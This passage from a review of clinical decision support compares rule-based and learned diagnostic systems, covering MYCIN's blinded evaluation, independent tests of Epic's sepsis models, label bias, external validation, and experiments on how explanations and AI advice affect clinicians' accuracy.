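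That labour was harder to justify because doctors made little use of the results. *Diagnostic Support* (1999) found that no large diagnostic expert system had come into widespread use in internal medicine. One obstacle for both kinds of system was the effort of entering data. Hasman reports that the desktop version of the Leeds program took five minutes per patient, or 75 to 100 minutes a day for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients. Doctors also saw little need for help. Hasman describes a study in which emergency department residents were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses, but fewer than 60% of the diagnoses were correct.

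Electronic records removed much of the data entry for both kinds of system, but they helped learned systems more because they also supplied the examples to learn from. In the 1970s, researchers who used old paper records found them incomplete and hard to interpret, and those who used new forms had to wait for new cases. The Leeds program started with 600 cases, whereas Jeong and colleagues took 75,200 prescriptions from a single hospital's records for 2020.

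For images, though, there was hardly any rule-based alternative to learning, because radiologists can't fully describe how they recognise a faint shadow as a tumour. *Large language models for disease diagnosis* attributes the rise of deep learning in diagnosis to larger datasets and more computing power. The image networks needed many labelled examples and could each do only one task, but *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* lists radiology, ophthalmology and dermatology among the specialties where they gave promising results.

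LLMs later made it possible to use a doctor's note as written, without the translation that DXplain needed. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* gives this as the reason LLMs have revived interest in diagnostic support. The same ability could help knowledge-based systems. Feldman and colleagues say that in preliminary work an LLM reliably extracted findings from case descriptions and translated them into DXplain's vocabulary.

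Accuracy only partly explains the shift to learning. The experiment by Leaper and colleagues is strong evidence for taking probabilities from data, and the gynaecological study found no benefit from adding expert knowledge. But DXplain performed comparably to two leading LLMs of 2024, and Sutton's results show how badly a learned system can perform outside the setting where it was developed. When a doctor has already collected a short list of findings, the direct comparisons show at most a modest advantage for learning. Its clearest advantage is with images and free text, because a knowledge-based system needs a person or another program to describe the case first.

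### Where hospitals still use rules

Researchers moved to learned systems much faster than hospitals did. In antibiotic prescribing, *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* found in 2025 that learned systems were still mostly experimental. The systems in everyday use at the US Veterans Health Administration and Britain's National Health Service relied on expert rules, as did the modules from Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records. Many learned systems had been tested only on old records from the institution that built them.

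Radiology is the main exception, since image analysis has few written rules to replace. Prescribing is nearly the opposite, because a drug's label already states its maximum dose and the combinations to avoid, and a pharmacist can check an alert against it. A model would need thousands of examples to learn a limit that someone can copy from the label in a minute. In the 2026 hybrid system, which included a model trained on 75,200 prescriptions, rules still produced 64 to 92% of the alerts at the three hospitals.

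## Tests on stored patient records

The cheapest way to test either kind of system is to use the records of patients whose care is over. Testers give the system what each record held at some point in the patient's stay and score its advice against a reference answer. The test puts nobody at risk, and testers can repeat it whenever the system changes. But the reference answer may be wrong, or the record may already contain the doctors' conclusions.

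### MYCIN and the disagreeing experts

Many medical decisions have no single right answer to test against. MYCIN's developers found this when they first evaluated its advice on bloodstream infections. The specialists who rated the advice disagreed about the best treatment, and because the study wasn't blinded, their ratings may also have been biased.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a better test, using meningitis cases. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN worked from a written summary of each case, and nobody changed the program for the test. Five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries. With MYCIN's advice and the treatment the patient had received, this gave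 ten prescriptions for each case.

Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. They saw the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, and didn't know that one prescriber was a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the evaluator considered it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where a treatable microbe went uncovered |
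|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, and the five specialists averaged 55.5%. But it led the best specialist by only two ratings, which could easily be chance with ten cases. The safer conclusion is that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the specialists and much better than the student.

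MYCIN's 65% would look poor without the human scores for comparison. Much of the shortfall came from disagreement among the evaluators. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four evaluators prescribed penicillin. The other four wanted a second antibiotic until the laboratory identified the microbe, and they rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

The last column of the table uses a more objective measure, whether the drugs would have worked against the microbe the laboratory eventually found. But overprescribing improves results on this measure. The doctors who had treated the patients never missed a treatable microbe, partly because they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Yu and colleagues therefore reported both measures.

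The researchers chose hard, varied cases, so the results may not apply to routine meningitis. The test also started from a tidy summary of each case, and it didn't measure whether doctors would use MYCIN or whether using it would help patients.

### Language models and cases they may have seen

Tests of LLMs also lack a reference answer. In *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI had 262 physicians write marking criteria for answers in 5,000 health conversations. Another language model then marked the answers, which makes it practical to grade thousands of them. The best model at the time, o3, scored 60%. As with MYCIN, this score is hard to interpret without knowing how doctors would score on the same criteria.

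Blinding is also harder than it was in 1979. MYCIN's output was a short list of drugs and doses, which was easy to put in the same format as a doctor's, whereas LLMs write paragraphs, often in a recognisable style. In the test by Vollmer and colleagues, for example, the experts nearly always recognised the answers that drew on the cancer guideline. An expert who expects the guideline to help may give those answers higher marks.

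An LLM's training data, often trillions of tokens, may also include the test material, a problem that MYCIN's evaluators didn't have to consider. Medical exam questions are online with their answers, and published case reports usually end with the diagnosis. If a model correctly names a rare disease from a famous case, the answer could come from reasoning or from memorization, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

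Developers can fit rules to familiar cases too, by adjusting them until the system gets those cases right. Yu and colleagues guarded against this by having an outsider choose the cases. An LLM's developer may not know what was in its training text, so testers need cases that were never online. Feldman and colleagues used unpublished hospital cases for this reason, and Gupta and colleagues had clinicians write new ones. New cases lose this advantage once someone publishes them.

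Even with fresh cases, the results depend heavily on which tasks researchers test. If the Mass General Brigham team had tested only the final diagnosis in 2026, the models would have looked nearly ready for use, and the team would have missed their poor lists of possible diagnoses.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis scores seem easier to test, because thousands of records show who developed sepsis and when. The best-studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model, from the health record vendor Epic. Epic built and tested the first version, a logistic regression model, on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It scored each hospital patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

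Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model in 2021, when hundreds of hospitals had already installed it. They used 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's threshold of 6, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case.

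Many of the patients with sepsis whom the model identified were already getting treatment. Only 183 of the patients it flagged, or one in 38, had sepsis and hadn't received timely antibiotics. These were the patients an alert could most plausibly have helped.

Most of the gap between the two AUROCs probably comes from different reference answers. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and hospitals bill differently. Epic also set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and doctors sometimes miss it. The Michigan team instead used criteria close to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).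 Singh criticised Epic for choosing a definition that isn't useful to hospitals or patients, but didn't accuse it of a mistake in its analysis.

### How late predictions made the model look early

Even the Michigan test was too generous. It counted scores from before a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, but doctors often start treatment earlier than that. An invented patient shows the problem:

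| Time | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | The patient arrives with a fever | 2 |
| 9:15 | Pulse rises slightly | 3 |
| 9:30 | A doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures and a lactate test | 3 |
| 10:00 | The doctor orders antibiotics | 4 |
| 10:15 | The model takes in the antibiotic order | 9 |
| 11:00 | New results complete the formal criteria for sepsis | 11 |

The doctor becomes suspicious and places orders. The orders enter the record, and the model uses them as inputs, so its score rises. The formal criteria are met only later, when the blood results arrive. A tester who takes the highest score before 11:00 finds a 9, which is over the threshold, and credits the model with 45 minutes' warning. But the doctor already suspected the problem 45 minutes before the alert would have fired. The highest score before the doctor acted was 3, so the model should count as having missed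 this patient.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They used 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues took the highest score from three different periods:

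| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row uses the same model and patients. The model looks excellent when all its scores are counted, but many of those scores came after sepsis had developed. In the last row, the model does no better than guessing. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these stays, so a nurse who picked patients at random would have found it about as often as one who followed the alerts.

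Early prediction is also harder because less information is available. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing assessments, age and similar facts, but none of the doctors' orders. When they removed the later scores, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Much of the drop for Epic's model therefore came from the harder task, and the rest probably came from its use of what doctors had done, including antibiotic orders.

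The last row may somewhat understate the model's performance. Lactate was the first order in nearly half of the sepsis cases, and a doctor can order it before concluding that the patient has sepsis. An alert soon after that order might still lead to earlier antibiotics. But when Kamran and colleagues removed only the scores that followed an antibiotic or fluid order, the AUROC was still only 0.55.

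The models in the chest drain and asthma examples also learned from what doctors did. A written rule could have the same fault, but a reader would probably question a sepsis rule that began "IF the doctor has ordered antibiotics". For a fitted model, the surest check is to compare the times of the scores with the times of the orders.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses boosted trees, and hospitals can refit it to their own patients. It is trained to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that combines signs of failing organs with suspected infection. Epic told the researchers who next tested the model that its AUROC was 0.83 to 0.86.

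Independent tests mostly agree with that figure. The first, by Currey and Tarabichi in 2025, covered 35,076 emergency department visits. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, give its result as an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the old version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, each of which had refitted it:

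| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one everywhere. It also passed the timing check, with an AUROC still at 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures.

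There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, on Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and left out patients who met the sepsis criteria during that time. This removed 10 to 30% of sepsis cases at each site, and a hospital can't leave those patients out. Second, the alerts were live, so an alert might have prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the Sepsis-3 definition. The model would then have helped to create the case it predicted. This effect was probably small, because sepsis rates didn't change after the new version arrived.

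Dutta and colleagues avoided it by running the model silently, with the scores hidden from clinicians. They covered 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, whose staff had trained the model on local records. They then scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis:

| Definition and its main use | Cases | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, for research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11% |
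| SEP-1, for Medicare's quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 | 7% |
| Adult Sepsis Event, for CDC surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 6% |

One definition of sepsis yielded two and a half times as many cases as another in the same patients. Any sepsis AUROC is therefore hard to interpret unless the definition is stated, and a developer could raise the AUROC just by changing the definition.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated the timing check and concluded that the model's performance didn't fall significantly. That holds for orders of antibiotics and blood cultures, but when they kept only the scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Precision rose at the same time, so the restriction had probably also changed the mix of patients.

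### One score per patient, or every score

Most of these AUROCs use only each patient's highest score. But a patient may get hundreds of scores, and staff see alerts throughout a stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared evaluation by patient with evaluation of individual predictions. It used 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals and the version of the model that Epic ships before any local refitting.

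With one score per patient, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When the highest score from the past two hours was used at each hour of the stay to predict sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the first method is biased. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so earlier false alarms don't count. For everyone else, it uses the whole stay, but their median stay was under five hours, which left little time for a false alarm.

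The hourly AUROC may be too pessimistic. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, and got 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients only with others at the same hour of their stay, so their AUROC gives the model no credit for predicting higher risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common. They also did not refit their model. The two studies agree much better on the number of alerts per true alert, since Wong and colleagues found one true alert in every 21 to 35 for sepsis within 12 hours. This figure is more useful than either AUROC to a hospital deciding whether its nurses can handle the alerts.

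Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden on clinicians. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model's AUROC dropped to 0.53. An early false alarm could silence the model just before the patient became ill.

### Labels that measure something else

A model can also predict its label well when the label is the wrong one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as more nursing support and appointments. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Need is hard to measure, so the developers trained the model to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year.

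Sicker people cost more on average, but at the same level of illness, the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score where patients qualified automatically for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

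A standard test on stored records would have missed this, because the model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with the patients' diagnoses and test results instead of with the label. The model didn't use race as an input. The remedy was to change the label from costs to chronic illnesses, and the retrained model selected many more Black patients.

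Sepsis labels have a similar weakness. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if someone took a culture and gave antibiotics. If doctors overlook a patient's sepsis, the record shows no sepsis, and an alert that correctly flags the patient is counted as a false positive.

The label can also come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real sepsis cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose to start 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. In the Boston-area study, the median warning came two hours before onset. The two studies had different patients, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a warning can come before the labelled onset and still come after a doctor would have wanted to start treatment.

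Bad labels can give a knowledge-based system an unfair score, but they don't change its rules. A learned system picks up the errors in training, and then scores well if testers use labels with the same errors.

### How often anyone checks

Most published models are never independently tested. In *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent and reveals worse prognostic discrimination*, Siontis, Tzoulaki and colleagues (2015) followed up 127 new models and found that 32 (25%) had been externally validated, only 22 of them by entirely different researchers. In medical imaging, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2019) report in *Design Characteristics of Studies Reporting the Performance of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that 6% of 516 studies of AI diagnosis included external validation. Both counts are old, and external validation may have become more common since.

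By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second Epic sepsis model, but the first study to test it at several health systems was not published until February 2026. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) searched for independent tests of all Epic's predictive tools and found 22 studies. Epic's performance figure for its index of which patients are deteriorating was close to the pooled result from these studies (0.80 versus 0.79), but its figure for the tool that predicts who is near the end of life was higher than the pooled result (0.89 versus 0.76).

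Two sets of standards are meant to make such studies easier to judge. TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024, is a checklist of 27 items for people writing up a prediction model. They should report where and when the data were collected, how they defined the outcome, how they handled missing values, how the model performed in different groups of patients, and whether others can obtain the code. Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues both followed it. The checklist covers only reporting, so a paper can satisfy every item even if the study was badly designed, as long as the faults are clearly described.

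Reviewers can use PROBAST+AI, which Moons, Damen and colleagues published in 2025, to assess these studies. They answer questions about the patients, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis, and judge the risk of bias in each area. One question in the original PROBAST is whether the inputs would be available when doctors use the model. The Epic model passes, because an antibiotic order is in the record as soon as the doctor makes it. Another is whether the outcome definition excludes the inputs, and a careful reviewer should notice that antibiotics appear in both. But neither question directly covers whether the doctor already knew the patient had the condition.

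Patel and colleagues used the original PROBAST and found no significant risk of bias in any of the three studies of the first sepsis model, although the Michigan timing problem affects one of them. Even a result with a low risk of bias may not apply elsewhere.

### Five hospitals and a sixth

One of the three studies tested the first Epic model at nine hospitals in one network. The AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.72 at five of them, but at two others it was 0.54 and 0.56, barely better than guessing. Someone who had tested the model only at those five would reasonably have expected about 0.70 at the next hospital.

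Pooling the results can hide this. Patel and colleagues combined 11 results for the model and got an average AUROC of 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. That interval describes the uncertainty about the average hospital. A hospital that is about to install the model needs a *prediction interval*, the range in which one new result is likely to fall. For 11 results with mean m and standard deviation s, a rough version is:

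m ± 2.23 × s × √(1 + 1/11)

Here m is 0.65 and s is 0.063, which gives a range from 0.50 to 0.79. The model might be anywhere from useless to fairly good at the next hospital. Adding enough hospitals would make the confidence interval arbitrarily narrow, but the prediction interval would stay wide because hospitals differ.

Some of the differences between hospitals have known causes. The model did worst at the two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of stays. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, it also did worse where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients, which would mean that the hospitals with the greatest need for the model are also where it works least well.

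The variables associated with sepsis can differ between services in the same hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared nine services within a single institution and found that 95% of the clinical variables were significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% were in intensive care. The smaller number of patients in intensive care may explain part of that gap. Scores with fixed rules lost accuracy where their variables were less informative, while learned models lost less, so written rules need local tests at least as much as learned models do.

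Refitting a model to local records helps, but hospitals can still need different alert thresholds. All four sites in the study by Wong and colleagues had refitted the model, yet the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more than the intended 40% of its cases. A hospital can find its own threshold by running the model silently first, as Mass General Brigham did for five and a half months before deciding whether to show anyone the alerts.

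## What clinicians ask to have explained, and what explanations do in experiments

Tests on stored records measure the quality of a system's advice, but in a hospital a clinician decides whether to follow it. Clinicians who accept good advice and reject bad advice can do better than the system alone. Developers add explanations largely to help clinicians tell good advice from bad. Some researchers have asked clinicians which explanations they want, and others have measured clinicians' decisions with and without explanations. Clinicians consistently want explanations, but in experiments explanations have done little to help them reject bad advice.

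### What clinicians say they want

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians about programs that would advise on diagnosis and treatment. They rated 15 possible demands on such a program, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The highest-rated demand, at 1.42, was that the program be able to explain its decisions. "Should never make an incorrect diagnosis" came second to last, at −0.45.

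Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was. The ratings don't fully support this conclusion. The statements about accuracy demanded perfection, which few doctors would expect even of a colleague, and physicians weren't asked to choose between a program that explained its advice and one that was right more often. The sample was also unusual, since 85 of the 146 physicians had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were the 41% who replied from a group of Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors. Still, the demands varied little between surgeons and internists or between academics and private practitioners.

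In 1981, explaining advice usually meant displaying the rules behind it. Learned systems have no such rules. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians from intensive care and emergency medicine at a children's hospital in Toronto about what they expect from these systems. The intensive care clinicians imagined an alarm warning of an impending cardiac arrest that they hadn't suspected.

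The clinicians wanted to know which measurements had caused the alarm, so that they could compare them with their own assessment and justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They accepted that a model would sometimes be wrong, provided they knew what information it lacked. High overall accuracy wasn't enough. They said they would keep using a tool if its predictions repeatedly matched what happened to their own patients. They also wanted a certainty score with each prediction, and some suggested hiding predictions with low scores to reduce the number of alarms. They saw some value in using a list of similar past patients for diagnosis, but not in an emergency, when nobody has time to read it.

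Clinicians may also change their minds once they see an explanation on a screen. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of software to recommend ventilator settings. Future users first chose five of 17 kinds of explanation from rough sketches. One of the five was a simplified IF-THEN rule that approximated how the learned model had reached its recommendation.

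The researchers then showed more realistic mock-ups to four physicians who had taken part in earlier stages of the project. All four rejected the rule, although three found it attractive and easy to understand. They worried that it would make the model look simpler than it was, and that inexperienced colleagues would learn unvalidated rules from it. One wrote, "False security". Their concerns resemble Rudin's objection to explaining an unreadable model with a simpler one. The physicians did like a chart of the measurements that most influenced the recommendation, though one wondered what to do with the information. Four nurses who saw the chart doubted they would use it at work.

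The study had eight participants and no working model, so it was more a design exercise than a test. It does show that a questionnaire about explanations in general can predict little. Clinicians can also sincerely like an explanation that makes their decisions worse, and an experiment is needed to detect this.

### Heatmaps and deliberately biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is faulty. They recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. Each participant reviewed nine *vignettes* (short case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinician made separate judgements about pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive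 pulmonary disease (COPD).

According to The Hospitalist, the first two vignettes had no AI advice and measured the clinicians' accuracy without help. The next six came with a model's ratings for the three conditions, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a US government summary, reports that the ratings were systematically biased in three of the vignettes. For example, one biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over.

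The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap of the X-ray with each rating and the other 231 to see only the ratings. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis, such as those showing low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these explanations obvious and expected clinicians who saw them to stop relying on the model.

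Without AI advice, the clinicians were right in 73% of their judgements. The advice changed this by the following number of percentage points:

| | Ratings only | Ratings and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy far more than the standard models raised it. The drop came mainly from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have. Heatmaps recovered only about two of the lost points, and *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy* (Gotkine, 2023) reports that this difference was not statistically significant.

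As a rough estimate from these figures, bias would cancel out a model's benefit if it affected about one patient in five without heatmaps (2.9 ÷ 14.2), or about one in three with them (4.4 ÷ 13.5). The difference between these two proportions could be due to chance.

In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour attributes the result to clinicians having to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. A doctor who sees bones highlighted has to realise that bone density is a sign of age, so the model may be using age as a shortcut for diagnosing pneumonia. Radiologists might have made that connection more often than these participants, who mostly order X-rays and treat the patients.

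A smaller experiment also found little benefit from heatmaps. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with no AI, then with a prediction, and then with a prediction and a saliency heatmap. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%, respectively. The prediction improved accuracy significantly, but adding the heatmap produced no further significant improvement. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

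Some studies with favourable results couldn't have detected whether explanations also persuade people to accept wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), for example, gave its participants only correct advice. Any persuasive explanation will look good in such a study.

### Doctors who had a language model and did no better

LLMs can answer follow-up questions, so a doctor can ask for whatever explanation they want. In the first large comparison, this didn't help much. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose cases with or without GPT-4, through ChatGPT. Both groups could also use their normal resources, such as Google and medical reference sites. The six cases came from Berner and colleagues' 1994 test of diagnostic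 programs and had never been published, so they couldn't have been in GPT-4's training data.

The physicians had an hour to complete as many cases as they could. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against them, chose the most likely, and suggested up to three next steps. Graders scored all of these parts without knowing whether the physician had GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was two points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8).

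The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, using a prompt they had refined beforehand. Its median score was 92%, and it scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it (confidence interval 2 to 30). The physicians who could use GPT-4 scored much lower than GPT-4 alone, and barely higher than the physicians without it.

The comparison somewhat favors GPT-4. GPT-4 had a carefully written prompt, whereas 14 of the 50 physicians had used ChatGPT at most once before. The scoring also gave points for listing findings for and against a diagnosis, which an LLM does readily but a doctor with ten minutes per case may not. But these differences probably don't explain the whole gap. Some physicians must have received better answers than their own and not adopted them, or never prompted the model in a way that produced such answers.

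Later results have been more encouraging. NEJM Clinician reports a trial in which 92 physicians made testing and treatment decisions in five complex cases, and those with GPT-4 did significantly better than those without it. Both trials used a model that is now old, so neither gives a good estimate of how much a current LLM would help.

### When the advice is wrong

The physicians in Goh's study seem to have relied on the machine too little. Most of the research is about the opposite problem, *automation bias*, which is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement would have been better.

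*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

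Training in AI doesn't seem to prevent the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician was given six vignettes and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three vignettes with flawed advice, the drop on those was about twice as large.

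Neither experiment included doctors working without advice. Correct suggestions raise accuracy, so comparing good advice with bad advice exaggerates the harm from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered their accuracy significantly below what they had achieved without help.

Doctors also make some of the same mistakes as an AI system without seeing its advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), an AI system listened to simulated consultations and suggested diagnoses while the physician was still talking to the patient. When its suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it reached the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), and physicians who couldn't see it did so in 19 of 47 (40%). The 17-point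 difference wasn't statistically significant. Without the comparison group, all 29 errors would have looked like automation bias.

### Step-by-step explanations from a language model

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the best recent result for explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 patients, each from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked alone. The other three groups saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

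| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group | Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Ranked list (first item) | 65% | +2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the control group. It also scored 7.2 points higher than the group that saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

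The last column gives little support for that conclusion. Radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often with step-by-step reasoning and with hardly any explanation. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it produced the reasoning, so some of the radiologists' gain may have come from better advice. When the researchers kept only cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format, the step-by-step group had no significant advantage. That analysis discards many cases where advice could make a difference, and another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness did favour step-by-step reasoning. The explanations may therefore have helped, but more by persuading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses than by helping them notice wrong ones.

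The ranked list did surprisingly badly, as radiologists who saw it usually gave GPT-4's first suggestion even when it was wrong. Doctors routinely use lists of possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, and DXplain gives its advice in the same form. The sets of cases GPT-4 got wrong were small and differed between formats, so the 80% may partly reflect cases that were hard for everyone.

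Other evidence is mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, describes one in which explanations improved clinicians' overall ability to accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones, but also lists it among the studies that found some over-reliance. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), clinicians tried to recognise genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Wrong AI predictions lowered their confidence slightly more when an explanation was included, which is a desirable effect, but the estimates were too imprecise to be conclusive.

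### What vignettes leave out

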